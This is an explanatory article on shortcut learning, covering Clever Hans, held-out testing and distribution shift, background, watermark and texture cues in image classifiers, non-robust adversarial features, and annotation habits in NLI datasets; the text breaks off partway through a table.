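# Shortcut learning: high test accuracy from cues that can fail

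## What a held-out test can and cannot show

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model gets answers right by relying on something that merely accompanies them. A program that sorts photographs of cows from photographs of camels may be reacting to grass and sand. If so, it will do well on new photographs with the usual backgrounds but badly on a cow in a desert. Developers normally judge such a program by a held-out test, in which they set some examples aside before training and count how many the finished model gets right. A high score is good evidence that the model will do well on further examples from the same source, but researchers still disagree about how well it predicts performance under other conditions.

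### Clever Hans

Psychologists met this problem with a horse named Hans. In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited Hans as an animal that could add, read, keep track of the calendar and name musical notes, answering by tapping a forefoot. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none, and von Osten was indeed not cheating. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests, and on 9 December 1904 the investigators announced that Hans could not reason, according to a 2013 article from the Center for Inquiry, a skeptics' organization. Pfungst published the full record of the tests in *Clever Hans* (1907).

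Pfungst's main method was to test each kind of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when he did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum.

| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the numeral on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Pointing out a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
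| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans evidently needed something from the questioner. Von Osten believed the horse relied on sound and could hear a question that a person only spoke inwardly. Pfungst tested sight by fitting Hans with large blinders. Hans got two answers right in the 35 tests where he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% right in the 56 where he could. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans had peered over the edge, and Hans was right in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted these doubtful cases as ones where Hans could not see the questioner, which made it look as if Hans did not need his eyes.

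Hans took his cues from the questioner's posture. People who had just asked a question bent forward slightly to watch his foot, and he began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst then asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and deliberately stayed bent until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six tests of this sort gave similar results.

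Von Osten's own demonstrations had never exposed any of this, although he asked new questions all the time. Every new question came with a questioner who knew the answer and stood in view, so the movement was always there to follow. Such cases are not peculiar to horses. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, retell a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of color. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odor. (The story reached the team by personal communication, so it is weaker evidence than Pfungst's tables.)

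### Training data, test data and distributions

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as an image, into an answer. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization, adjusts those numbers to make the average error on the training data as small as possible. Developers first train many current models on broad data, which is called pre-training, and then adapt them to a particular task. Success on the training data proves little. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that a model can get a perfect score there by memorizing every example and looking up the answer.

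Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split into training data and held-out test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a philosophical study of such tests, uses Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the field's practice that researchers accept a new method largely because it beats the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark, which is a shared test.

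The reasoning behind a held-out test depends on the assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, in which each combination of input and answer has a fixed probability. Researchers call such examples i.i.d., short for "independent and identically distributed". Randomly splitting a single dataset satisfies this assumption, whatever oddities the dataset has. The share of correct answers on such a test is called the in-distribution accuracy.

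Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, without using any sign of the disease. It would have scored just as well on a held-out test drawn from the same samples, because that test would also have contained sick older men and healthy students.

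Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on follow a different distribution from its training data. The share of correct answers on the new data is called out-of-distribution accuracy. There are several kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between input and answer stays the same, as when a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to classify cartoons of them. In label shift, some answers become more or less common, as a diagnosis does when a disease spreads. In concept shift, the meaning of an answer changes; for example, Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks. Without some assumption about how the old and new distributions are related, no method can guarantee any accuracy on the new data. For example, if every "cat" now counted as a "dog" and the photographs stayed the same, the inputs would not reveal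 the change.

Accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is rare. If one patient in twenty has a disease, a model that calls everybody healthy is right 95% of the time. Medical studies therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Validation and the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, a set of Stanford course notes, gives an example. The software company Epic Systems reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but researchers at the hospital system Michigan Medicine then measured 0.63 on 27,697 patients. If 100 patients with sepsis are each paired with 100 without, a model with an AUC of 0.63 ranks about 6,300 of the 10,000 pairs correctly, compared with 7,600 to 8,300 at the AUCs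 Epic reported. The notes attribute the drop to patterns specific to one hospital system's patients and record-keeping. That is plausible, but a fall in AUC does not by itself show which pattern failed.

### Stars and moons

A cue is any property of an input that a model can use to predict the answer. The intended feature is the property that the designers wanted the model to use. A model's decision rule is the mapping from inputs to answers that it learns. Geirhos and colleagues sort these rules into four sets, each inside the one before.

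In a toy task of telling a picture of a star from a picture of a moon, the possible rules form four nested sets. The first set holds every rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, since pictures of both shapes contain white pixels. The second holds the rules that get the training pictures right, though some of these overfit, meaning they fail on new pictures from the same source. The third holds the rules that also pass the held-out test, and the fourth holds only the intended solution, which keeps working when conditions change. Shortcuts are in the third set but not the fourth, so they pass the held-out test but fail under other conditions.

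In one experiment, researchers made 4,000 training pictures, half with a star and half with a moon. Stars appeared only in the top right and bottom left quarters, and moons only in the other two. A model could therefore tell stars from moons by at least three rules: use the shape, use the location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. No test on pictures laid out in the same way can show which of these rules the model learned.

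The team trained a fully connected network, in which every unit receives signals from every unit in the previous layer, on the pictures. It reached 100% accuracy in training and easily sorted new pictures with the same layout. When the team placed the shapes anywhere on the canvas in 2,000 further pictures, accuracy fell to 51.0%. A rule based only on location should score about 50%, because a randomly placed star lands in a "star" quarter half the time.

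A second network, trained on the same pictures, scored 100% in training and 100% on the scattered shapes. This network was convolutional, meaning that it passes small filters over the whole picture. This version also averages the filters' output over all positions before the last step, which therefore receives little information about location. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly, and only the scattered shapes revealed the difference between them. Later researchers found that full-sized models with equal scores can also behave differently under new conditions. The toy example is extreme because location always predicted the answer, whereas in most real data a cue agrees with the answer often but not always.

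### A cue that outscores the intended feature

Suppose a task has two equally common answers, and a cue agrees with the right one in 95% of the data. A rule based on the intended feature is right 90% of the time, perhaps because the signs of disease on a scan are sometimes faint. A rule based on the cue scores 5 points higher on the held-out test, so anyone who chooses by score will choose it.

If the cue becomes random and agrees with the answer half the time, the cue rule scores 50%. If the cue reverses and agrees in only 5% of cases, the cue rule scores 5%. The rule that uses the intended feature scores 90% in both cases, as long as that feature's relationship to the answer hasn't changed.

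It might seem that a sensible model would use both signals. In this case that gains nothing. Assume that the two rules make their mistakes independently. In 10,000 test cases they disagree about 1,400 times; the cue is right in 950 of those cases and the intended feature in 450. So the best policy in a disagreement is to follow the cue, and where they agree there is nothing to decide. The combination with the lowest average error is therefore the cue rule alone. (A graded signal that is sometimes nearly certain would be worth consulting; a bare yes or no is not.)

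Average accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of cases a model gets wrong. Researchers use "group" to mean all the examples that share both an answer and a cue value, so two answers and two cue values make four groups. The cue rule is always right in the two groups where the cue matches the answer and always wrong in the other two, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%. The intended rule, still assuming independent mistakes, gets 90% in every group. The held-out test therefore contains evidence against the cue rule, in the 5% of cases where the cue doesn't match the answer, but to find it someone has to suspect the cue and record its value for each case.

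*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) works out the general case. It measures agreement as a correlation from −1 to 1, so 95% agreement becomes 0.9 and 90% becomes 0.8. The cue rule beats the reliable rule in training when its average correlation there is higher. On new data, it loses only if its correlation falls below the reliable rule's, and it does worse than guessing only if its correlation turns negative. A model can therefore adopt a shortcut without being harmed by it. If the cue's agreement in the example fell from 95% to 91%, the cue rule would still beat the reliable rule.

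### The precision of the score

A bigger test would not have changed the choice. How far a measured score can stray from the true one is the subject of Hoeffding's inequality, which Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) give in their lecture notes for a course at Georgia Tech. For a model with a fixed decision rule and n independent test cases,

P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

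Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives a margin of ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 cases, the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. The interval around the cue rule's 95% accuracy is then 93.6% to 96.4%, and the interval around the other rule's 90% is 88.6% to 91.4%. These intervals don't overlap, so the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The bound holds for a model of any size and any inner workings, which is a large part of the appeal of held-out tests. It is also cautious, since the approximate calculation in Dive into Deep Learning gives a margin of one percentage point for 10,000 cases, even for the error rate that is hardest to estimate.

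The guarantee has two conditions. First, nobody can have chosen the model by looking at the test cases. If a developer tries twenty models on one test, according to the textbook, it may be impossible to rule out that at least one of them received a misleading score. Second, the guarantee covers only the distribution that supplied the test cases, because "true accuracy" in the formula means accuracy over that distribution. The cue rule's measured 95% is correct to within 1.4 points for that distribution, but it is 45 points too high for data in which the cue has become random.

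Collecting more data of the same kind does not help distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. If two rules give the same answer on every input that the distribution can produce, they have the same training error and the same test score, however many examples are used. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example from graph problems, which concern points joined by lines. The intended task is to decide whether two points lie on the same closed loop, exactly half its length apart. In the training examples, this is true if and only if the two points are connected at all, so a model's answers on those examples cannot show which condition it is checking.

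If the two rules rarely disagree, a held-out test may miss the difference. For rules that disagree on one input in 10,000, a test of 10,000 cases has about a 37% chance of containing no such input. If they disagree often, as in the 95/90 example, more data will reveal the difference but favor the cue rule, which is more accurate on that distribution. A million more cases would make that result almost certain.

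A test can show whether a model relies on a cue or on the intended feature if it includes cases where the two point to different answers. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses such cases to test robots that act on camera images and verbal instructions. Its in-distribution tests keep the pairings of task and visual cue from training, while its out-of-distribution tests swap them, so that a robot following the cue attempts the wrong task. The paper also reports how often the robot attempts that particular wrong task, which is better evidence of a shortcut than failure alone, since a robot can fail for many reasons. Pfungst had done much the same with the horse Clever Hans when he stayed bent forward until the 14th tap. Both procedures require the tester to have a cue in mind already.

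### Three senses of "spurious"

Researchers usually call the wrong kind of cue "spurious", and they mean at least three things by it. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal but arises by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use the moon as an example. The range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the moon's phase, but changing the tide would not brighten the night. Although this correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from night light might do reasonably well.

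In the second sense, a correlation is spurious if it holds in the data at hand but fails elsewhere. In the third, it is spurious if people did not intend the model to use it, whether because it seems irrelevant to the task, because no human would use it, or because using it does harm. Bell and Wang sorted 287 machine-learning papers on the subject by their objection to such correlations. The most common was failure to generalize (44% of papers), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), harm (28%) and unlikeness to human judgment (18%); a paper could count under several headings. Only 12 papers, or 4%, used a causal definition. Sorting papers takes judgment, and other readers would have classified some of them differently, but hardly enough to close the gap between 4% and 44%.

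A cue can be a shortcut in one sense but not in another. Most nurses are women, so the link between the job and a person's sex is fairly stable, but people may still reasonably object to an image generator that draws only women when a user asks for a nurse. A strict causal test can also exclude useful cues. Diseases cause symptoms and not the reverse, so a rule that admitted only causes of the answer would stop a diagnostic model from using the symptoms its designers want it to use.

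From here on, "spurious" has the second sense. A spurious feature is a cue that predicts the answer in the data at hand but whose link to the answer can break elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a feature, so it works on test data like the training data and fails when the link breaks. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed formal definition. A recent and fairly strict one, in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), fits this sense well. It requires that during training the spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, and that during deployment it carries none.

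Using stability as the criterion still requires someone to judge where the link should hold. Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely specify this, and that no correlation survives every conceivable change of distribution, so without some limit every correlation would count as spurious. A cue may generalize to images from another city but not to images from another continent. A model that recognizes which hospital made a scan and guesses the diagnosis from that may work for years at the original hospitals, but the same cue is spurious for a company that wants to sell the model to other hospitals.

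## Image recognition from 2011: backgrounds and textures

Computer-vision researchers train and test their models on large collections of labeled photographs. A good score is evidence that a model can recognize cars in general, for example, only if the collection's photographs resemble those found elsewhere. Most builders of the collections in use around 2010 wanted them to be as varied as the visual world, and many took their images from the internet. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) checked how close the collections came to that variety.

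### Collections that a classifier can tell apart

Torralba and Efros began with a game called "Name That Dataset", in which players match photographs to the collections they came from. Most people in their labs got more than 75% right. They also trained classifiers to name the collection, using 1,000 images from each of 12 collections, and tested them on 300 new images from each. The best classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. If the 12 collections had been fair samples of the same visual world, no classifier could have beaten guessing.

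The collections differed partly in subject matter, with more city streets in some and more landscapes in others. The pair therefore repeated the test on cars alone, cropped from the photographs in five collections. The classifier still identified the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection mostly showed cars from the side, another had many racing cars, and in a third small objects often hid part of the car.

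These peculiarities matter if a model trained to recognize cars depends on them. Torralba and Efros trained models on each of six collections to decide whether a photograph contains a car, then tested every model on all six. They scored the models by average precision, which is 100% when a model ranks every photograph with a car above every photograph without one.

| Test photographs from | Model trained on the same collection | Average of models trained on the other five |
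|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2% | 10.6% |
| LabelMe | 34.0% | 28.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2% | 22.7% |
| ImageNet | 57.4% | 29.4% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9% | 39.4% |
| MSRC | 68.4% | 34.1% |

On average, the score fell from 53.4% to 27.5%. Each row of the table uses a single test set, which makes the comparison fair. Comparing one model's scores across test sets can mislead, because some sets are much easier than others. A model trained on ImageNet to recognize people scored 20.7% on ImageNet but averaged 33.9% elsewhere, because it scored very high on Caltech-101 and MSRC. Models did not always do worse on unfamiliar datasets. For example, a model trained on ImageNet was slightly better at recognizing cars in PASCAL VOC than one trained on PASCAL VOC itself (36.0% against 35.2%).

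Torralba and Efros suggested several causes. Keyword searches return particular kinds of pictures, and photographers tend to frame objects in similar ways; in an image search for "mug", nearly all the handles pointed right. People also disagree about labels. Another cause is the choice of photographs without the object. Almost every picture of a boat shows water, so a model can succeed by detecting water unless its training data also include plenty of rivers and lakes without boats. When Torralba and Efros tested car detectors against car-free images pooled from all six collections, the scores for SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL VOC fell by 16% to 20%.

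A model can score lower on another collection without having learned a shortcut. Torralba and Efros point out that if a collection's "cars" are all racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable method trained on it will recognize a family sedan from the side. Such a model lacks information about cars, which is a different fault from relying on the wrong cue. To tell the two faults apart, researchers need to keep the objects much the same and change their surroundings.

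### Animals in new places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, illustrate the problem with photographs of cows. The commercial recognition service Clarifai labeled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a picture of cows on a beach, its five most confident labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside picture, it gave the label "mammal" but not "cow".

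The team also ran a larger study with camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving passes. The background at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. The team used 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days, then tested it on pictures from the same cameras on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine other cameras.

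The network misidentified 19.1% of the animals at the familiar cameras and 41.0% at the new ones. Most earlier studies could not have detected this gap, because they trained and tested their systems at the same camera locations, according to *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019). Their test pictures were held out from training, as is usual, but had the same backgrounds as the training pictures.

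To reduce the influence of the background, Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to a box around the animal and trained again. Errors fell to 8.1% at familiar cameras and 19.6% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the background caused part of it, but the error rate at new cameras was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. A box around a coyote still contains some brush, and the cameras differed in lighting, flash and angle, so the experiment doesn't identify which cue failed. The overall mix of species was similar at familiar and new cameras, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

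More pictures from the same cameras helped little. Accuracy on cropped animals at new cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the available training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Moving to new cameras reduced accuracy much less for locating animals than for naming them. Average precision for drawing a box in the right place fell only from about 77% at familiar cameras to 71% at new ones, and the difference nearly vanished when the model could use a whole burst of pictures. *WildIng* (2026) pairs these camera photographs with pictures from the African savanna to study recognition across regions.

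### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, changed the backgrounds directly. They grouped some of the categories in ImageNet, the image collection used to train many of the best-known image models of the 2010s, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. They first trained models on pictures with the object removed. These models classified about 40% to 50% of complete photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds contained information about the class.

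Background information is harmful only when it overrides the object in a model's classification. To test for that, the team cut objects out of their photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. One set of pictures used backgrounds from other photographs of the same class, so a fish might get the background from another fish photograph, while the other set used backgrounds from a random class. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges that could lower accuracy by themselves, but both sets had them, so the difference in accuracy between the sets measures the effect of mismatched backgrounds.

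Models trained on the nine classes lost 13 to 22 percentage points of accuracy when the backgrounds were randomized. Models trained on all of ImageNet lost 6 to 14 points. The team could not explain why the second group did better. Training on finer categories narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same classes barely changed it.

For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the model answer with the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case, found by searching through many backgrounds, so the average losses above are a better guide to ordinary use.

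Backgrounds are also useful. The model needed the background to classify about 35% of ordinary test photographs correctly. Training on objects with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points but lowered it on ordinary photographs. People use context too, especially when an object is blurred.

The team found that models with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to do better on every altered version of the pictures. They did better when shown only the background, yet a mismatched background misled them less. So in this experiment, higher accuracy on the standard test did not come with greater dependence on backgrounds.

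### The horse and the copyright tag

PASCAL VOC was one of the better collections in Torralba and Efros's comparison. The car model trained on it lost an average of only 7% of its score when tested on other collections. But PASCAL VOC's horse pictures contained a cue unrelated to horses.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two models that both scored very well on the 2007 version of the collection. One was a deep neural network that others had pre-trained on a larger set of images. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes the statistics of many small patches. To see what each model relied on, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the model's output score and passes it back through the layers, dividing it at each step among the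 inputs that contributed to it. The result is a number for every pixel, and together the numbers add up to the original score:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x).

The numbers can be shown as colors in a heatmap. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag there naming their source.

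A heatmap only suggests what a model uses, so the team edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision and left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari switched the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap because they changed the cue and showed whether the decision changed. Pfungst's blinders were stronger evidence than watching Hans the horse for the same reason.

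According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organizers had collected the images automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. Neither the organizers nor the competitors noticed this for many years. The test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so models that relied on the watermark still scored well. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, had already used the same heatmap method to look for flaws in this collection.

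The deep network passed the horse test, but when Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered its heatmaps, they found that it recognized some airplanes by the padding that software adds to make a picture square. Around airplanes, this padding was usually plain blue, like the sky. Changing how the software padded pictures strongly affected the network's output.

### A cat's shape with an elephant's skin

An animal's skin is a harder case than a watermark because it belongs to the object and usually identifies it correctly. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked whether convolutional networks recognize objects by their shape or by their surface. Many researchers believed that these networks assemble edges into parts and parts into whole objects. Some existing evidence contradicted this, since networks could classify pictures whose overall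 layout had been scrambled and did badly on sketches.

In ordinary photographs, shape and texture agree, so the team made pictures in which they disagreed, in these steps:

1. They chose 16 everyday categories, such as cat, elephant, bottle and truck, and collected 160 pictures of single objects on white backgrounds.
2. They collected 48 texture pictures, three for each category. An elephant texture was a patch of skin, and a bottle texture was a crowd of bottles.
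3. They kept only object and texture pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.
4. They combined pairs with style transfer, a technique that repeatedly adjusts an image until its layout resembles one picture and its fine surface patterns resemble another.

This gave 1,280 pictures, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis excluded pictures whose two categories matched.

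The best-known example is a picture that combines the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, labeled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" at 71.1%. For the combined picture, its top answer was "Indian elephant" at 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

Ten people saw each combined picture for a fraction of a second and clicked one of 16 icons. The team told them there was no right or wrong answer and did not mention shape or texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A substantial share of all answers matched neither, because many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. The team told another ten people to answer by texture and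 ignore shape, but they still tended to choose the shape.

The result depended partly on how the team combined shape and texture. In a control experiment, they filled one object's silhouette with another's texture and left the rest of the picture white, and the networks' bias toward texture was weaker. The team considered these pictures harder to interpret because they don't separate shape and texture cleanly, but the control is still a reason not to treat the percentages as fixed properties of the networks.

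The team then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. The outlines mostly survived, but the texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape 81% of the time on pictures like the cat-and-elephant one, compared with 22% for the same network design trained on the original pictures. The preference for texture must therefore have come largely from the training data.

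The two versions also transferred differently. The team counted an answer as correct if the right category was among a network's top five guesses. The network trained on normal photographs scored 92.9% on normal photographs and 16.4% on painted ones. The network trained on painted pictures scored 79.0% on painted pictures and 82.6% on normal photographs. Networks restricted to one patch 9 pixels wide at a time scored 70.0% on normal photographs and 10.0% on painted ones. Evidently, a model can do well on ImageNet's standard test by using small-scale detail without the overall shape.

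The evidence is mixed for the claim in the paper's title that increasing the preference for shape improves accuracy and robustness. In the team's own tests, the network trained only on painted pictures handled most distortions better than the normal network, but did worse on blurred images. On a separate set of 15 kinds of damage, including noise, fog and compression, its average error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the normal network's 76.7. Training on both painted and normal pictures lowered the score to 69.3. The most shape-oriented network was therefore not the most robust, and some of the benefit may come from the greater variety of training pictures.

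### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Neural networks respond to textures that people can see, such as an elephant's skin, and also to changes too small for people to notice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a model get it wrong. For example, a photograph may still look like a dog to a person while the model answers "cat". Many researchers regarded such errors as statistical accidents or as side effects of inputs with thousands of dimensions.

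Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the altered patterns are often real evidence about the answer. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two possible answers, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the answer:

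E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. The feature is robustly useful if it stays useful after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A feature that is useful but not robust helps a model classify ordinary images, but an adversary can alter an image so that the feature misleads the model. Ordinary training uses only unaltered images, so it doesn't favor robust features over non-robust ones.

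To show that useful fragile features exist, the team relabeled a set of training images. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, altered its pixels slightly until a standard model classified it as a cat, and changed its label to "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabeled. The team trained a new model on it and tested that model on normal, correctly labeled photographs.

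On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, a model trained on the original data scored 95.3%. A model trained on the altered pictures, with the new labels chosen at random, scored 63.3%, well above the 10% expected from guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the corresponding scores were 96.6% and 87.9%.

A stricter version of the experiment assigned the new labels by a fixed rule, so every dog, for example, became a "cat". A model that learned from the visible animals would call normal dogs "cat" and get almost everything wrong. The model scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, so it must have learned the faint patterns of the new category even though the visible content consistently belonged to a different one.

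Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon". Training a model to maximize accuracy does not favor ears and tails over other equally predictive patterns, so the problem is a mismatch between the patterns that improve accuracy and the ones people wanted the model to use. The argument about texture therefore also applies to patterns that no person would think to list. Looking through the training pictures might have exposed the horse tags, but it cannot find every unintended cue.

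Other researchers objected that the experiment does not explain all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues report two responses. Gabriel Goh found that in the version with random labels, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that had leaked into the altered pictures. Such leakage cannot explain the accuracy in the stricter version, where visible features lead to wrong answers. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool a model but can't be used to train a new model to classify normal images, so they apparently exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the relabeling experiment and calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular trained model.

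Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial errors can have other causes. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that ordinary training uses faint but predictive patterns in normal photographs. These patterns help a model classify held-out test images but fail when someone deliberately edits the image. A model that depends on them may therefore be as accurate on ordinary photographs as its test score suggests, and still be unsafe wherever someone has a motive to fool it.

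### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, re-examined the experiment that used the cat with the elephant's skin and found three faults. The texture pictures also contained color and pieces of outline, so a network that answered "elephant" might not have been responding to texture alone. Style transfer applied the texture to the background as well as the object, so the texture filled more of the picture than the object did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them toward shape.

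The team also objected to asking which cue a model follows when two conflict, because it may follow the more prominent one even if it could do well without that cue in a normal photograph. They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted large-scale shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the squares, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and they removed color by converting pictures to gray.

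Twenty people and a range of models classified 800 photographs in 16 categories. The people chose from written category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy as a share of each participant's or model's accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| | Large-scale shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
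| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues found that the standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they reduced texture but only 28% when they broke up local shape. From this they conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias toward texture. A newer procedure that trained the same network design for longer, with more varied alterations of the training pictures, raised the 28% to 62%. Not all newer models improved, and EfficientNet kept only 24%. CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, came closest to people.

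The comparison between 80% and 28% is weakened by the shuffle being more severe than the smoothing filter. By the team's own measurements, the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. A filter that removed all the texture might have hurt the network's performance much more. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares. The newer training may also have had an unfair advantage because, as the team notes, some training procedures alter pictures in ways that resemble the shuffling test.

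It is safer to compare people and networks on the same damaged pictures. With texture reduced, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet50 lost 20%. With local shape disrupted, people lost 24% and the network lost 72%. The standard network thus depended more than people did on both texture and local shape. The boundary between the two also depends partly on how they are defined. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape, and some of what they called texture would count as local shape in the later study.

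The evidence still supports the claim that convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training rely more than people do on small-scale detail, and that they often follow it when it conflicts with an object's overall shape. The stronger claim, that texture matters more to them than shape in normal photographs, is not well supported. Both teams substantially changed the preference for texture by changing the training, so it is not an unavoidable result of the networks' design. Burgert and colleagues also cite earlier work in which neither a shape preference nor a texture preference reliably predicted how well a model generalizes.

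Texture can even be the intended feature. The same team trained ResNet50 networks on other kinds of images. The networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs depended most on texture, while those trained on medical images were the most sensitive to color. Farmland and residential districts have no standard outline, and they are recognizable from above largely by their repeating surface patterns.

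## Language benchmarks from 2016: answers found without the question

To find out what an image model relies on, researchers have to cut objects out of photographs or change their surroundings. Many language tasks allow a simpler check, because each example has two parts and a researcher can delete one. If a model still answers correctly without the part that poses the problem, the other part must contain a cue.

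Researchers have studied this most closely in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The answer is usually one of entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction (the premise rules it out) or neutral (the premise leaves it open). Some researchers treated the task as a test of general language understanding, since judging what follows from a sentence can involve almost any aspect of meaning.

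### The writers' habits

Paid online workers wrote much of the two largest datasets, SNLI (about 550,000 sentence pairs) and MultiNLI (about 425,000). Each worker saw a sentence A and wrote three sentences to go with it: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. In SNLI, sentence A was a photo caption, such as "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that the workers had fallen into habits when writing their sentences.

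| Relation to the caption | Sentence B | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Implied | "There are at least three people on a loading dock." | Replace details with something vaguer |
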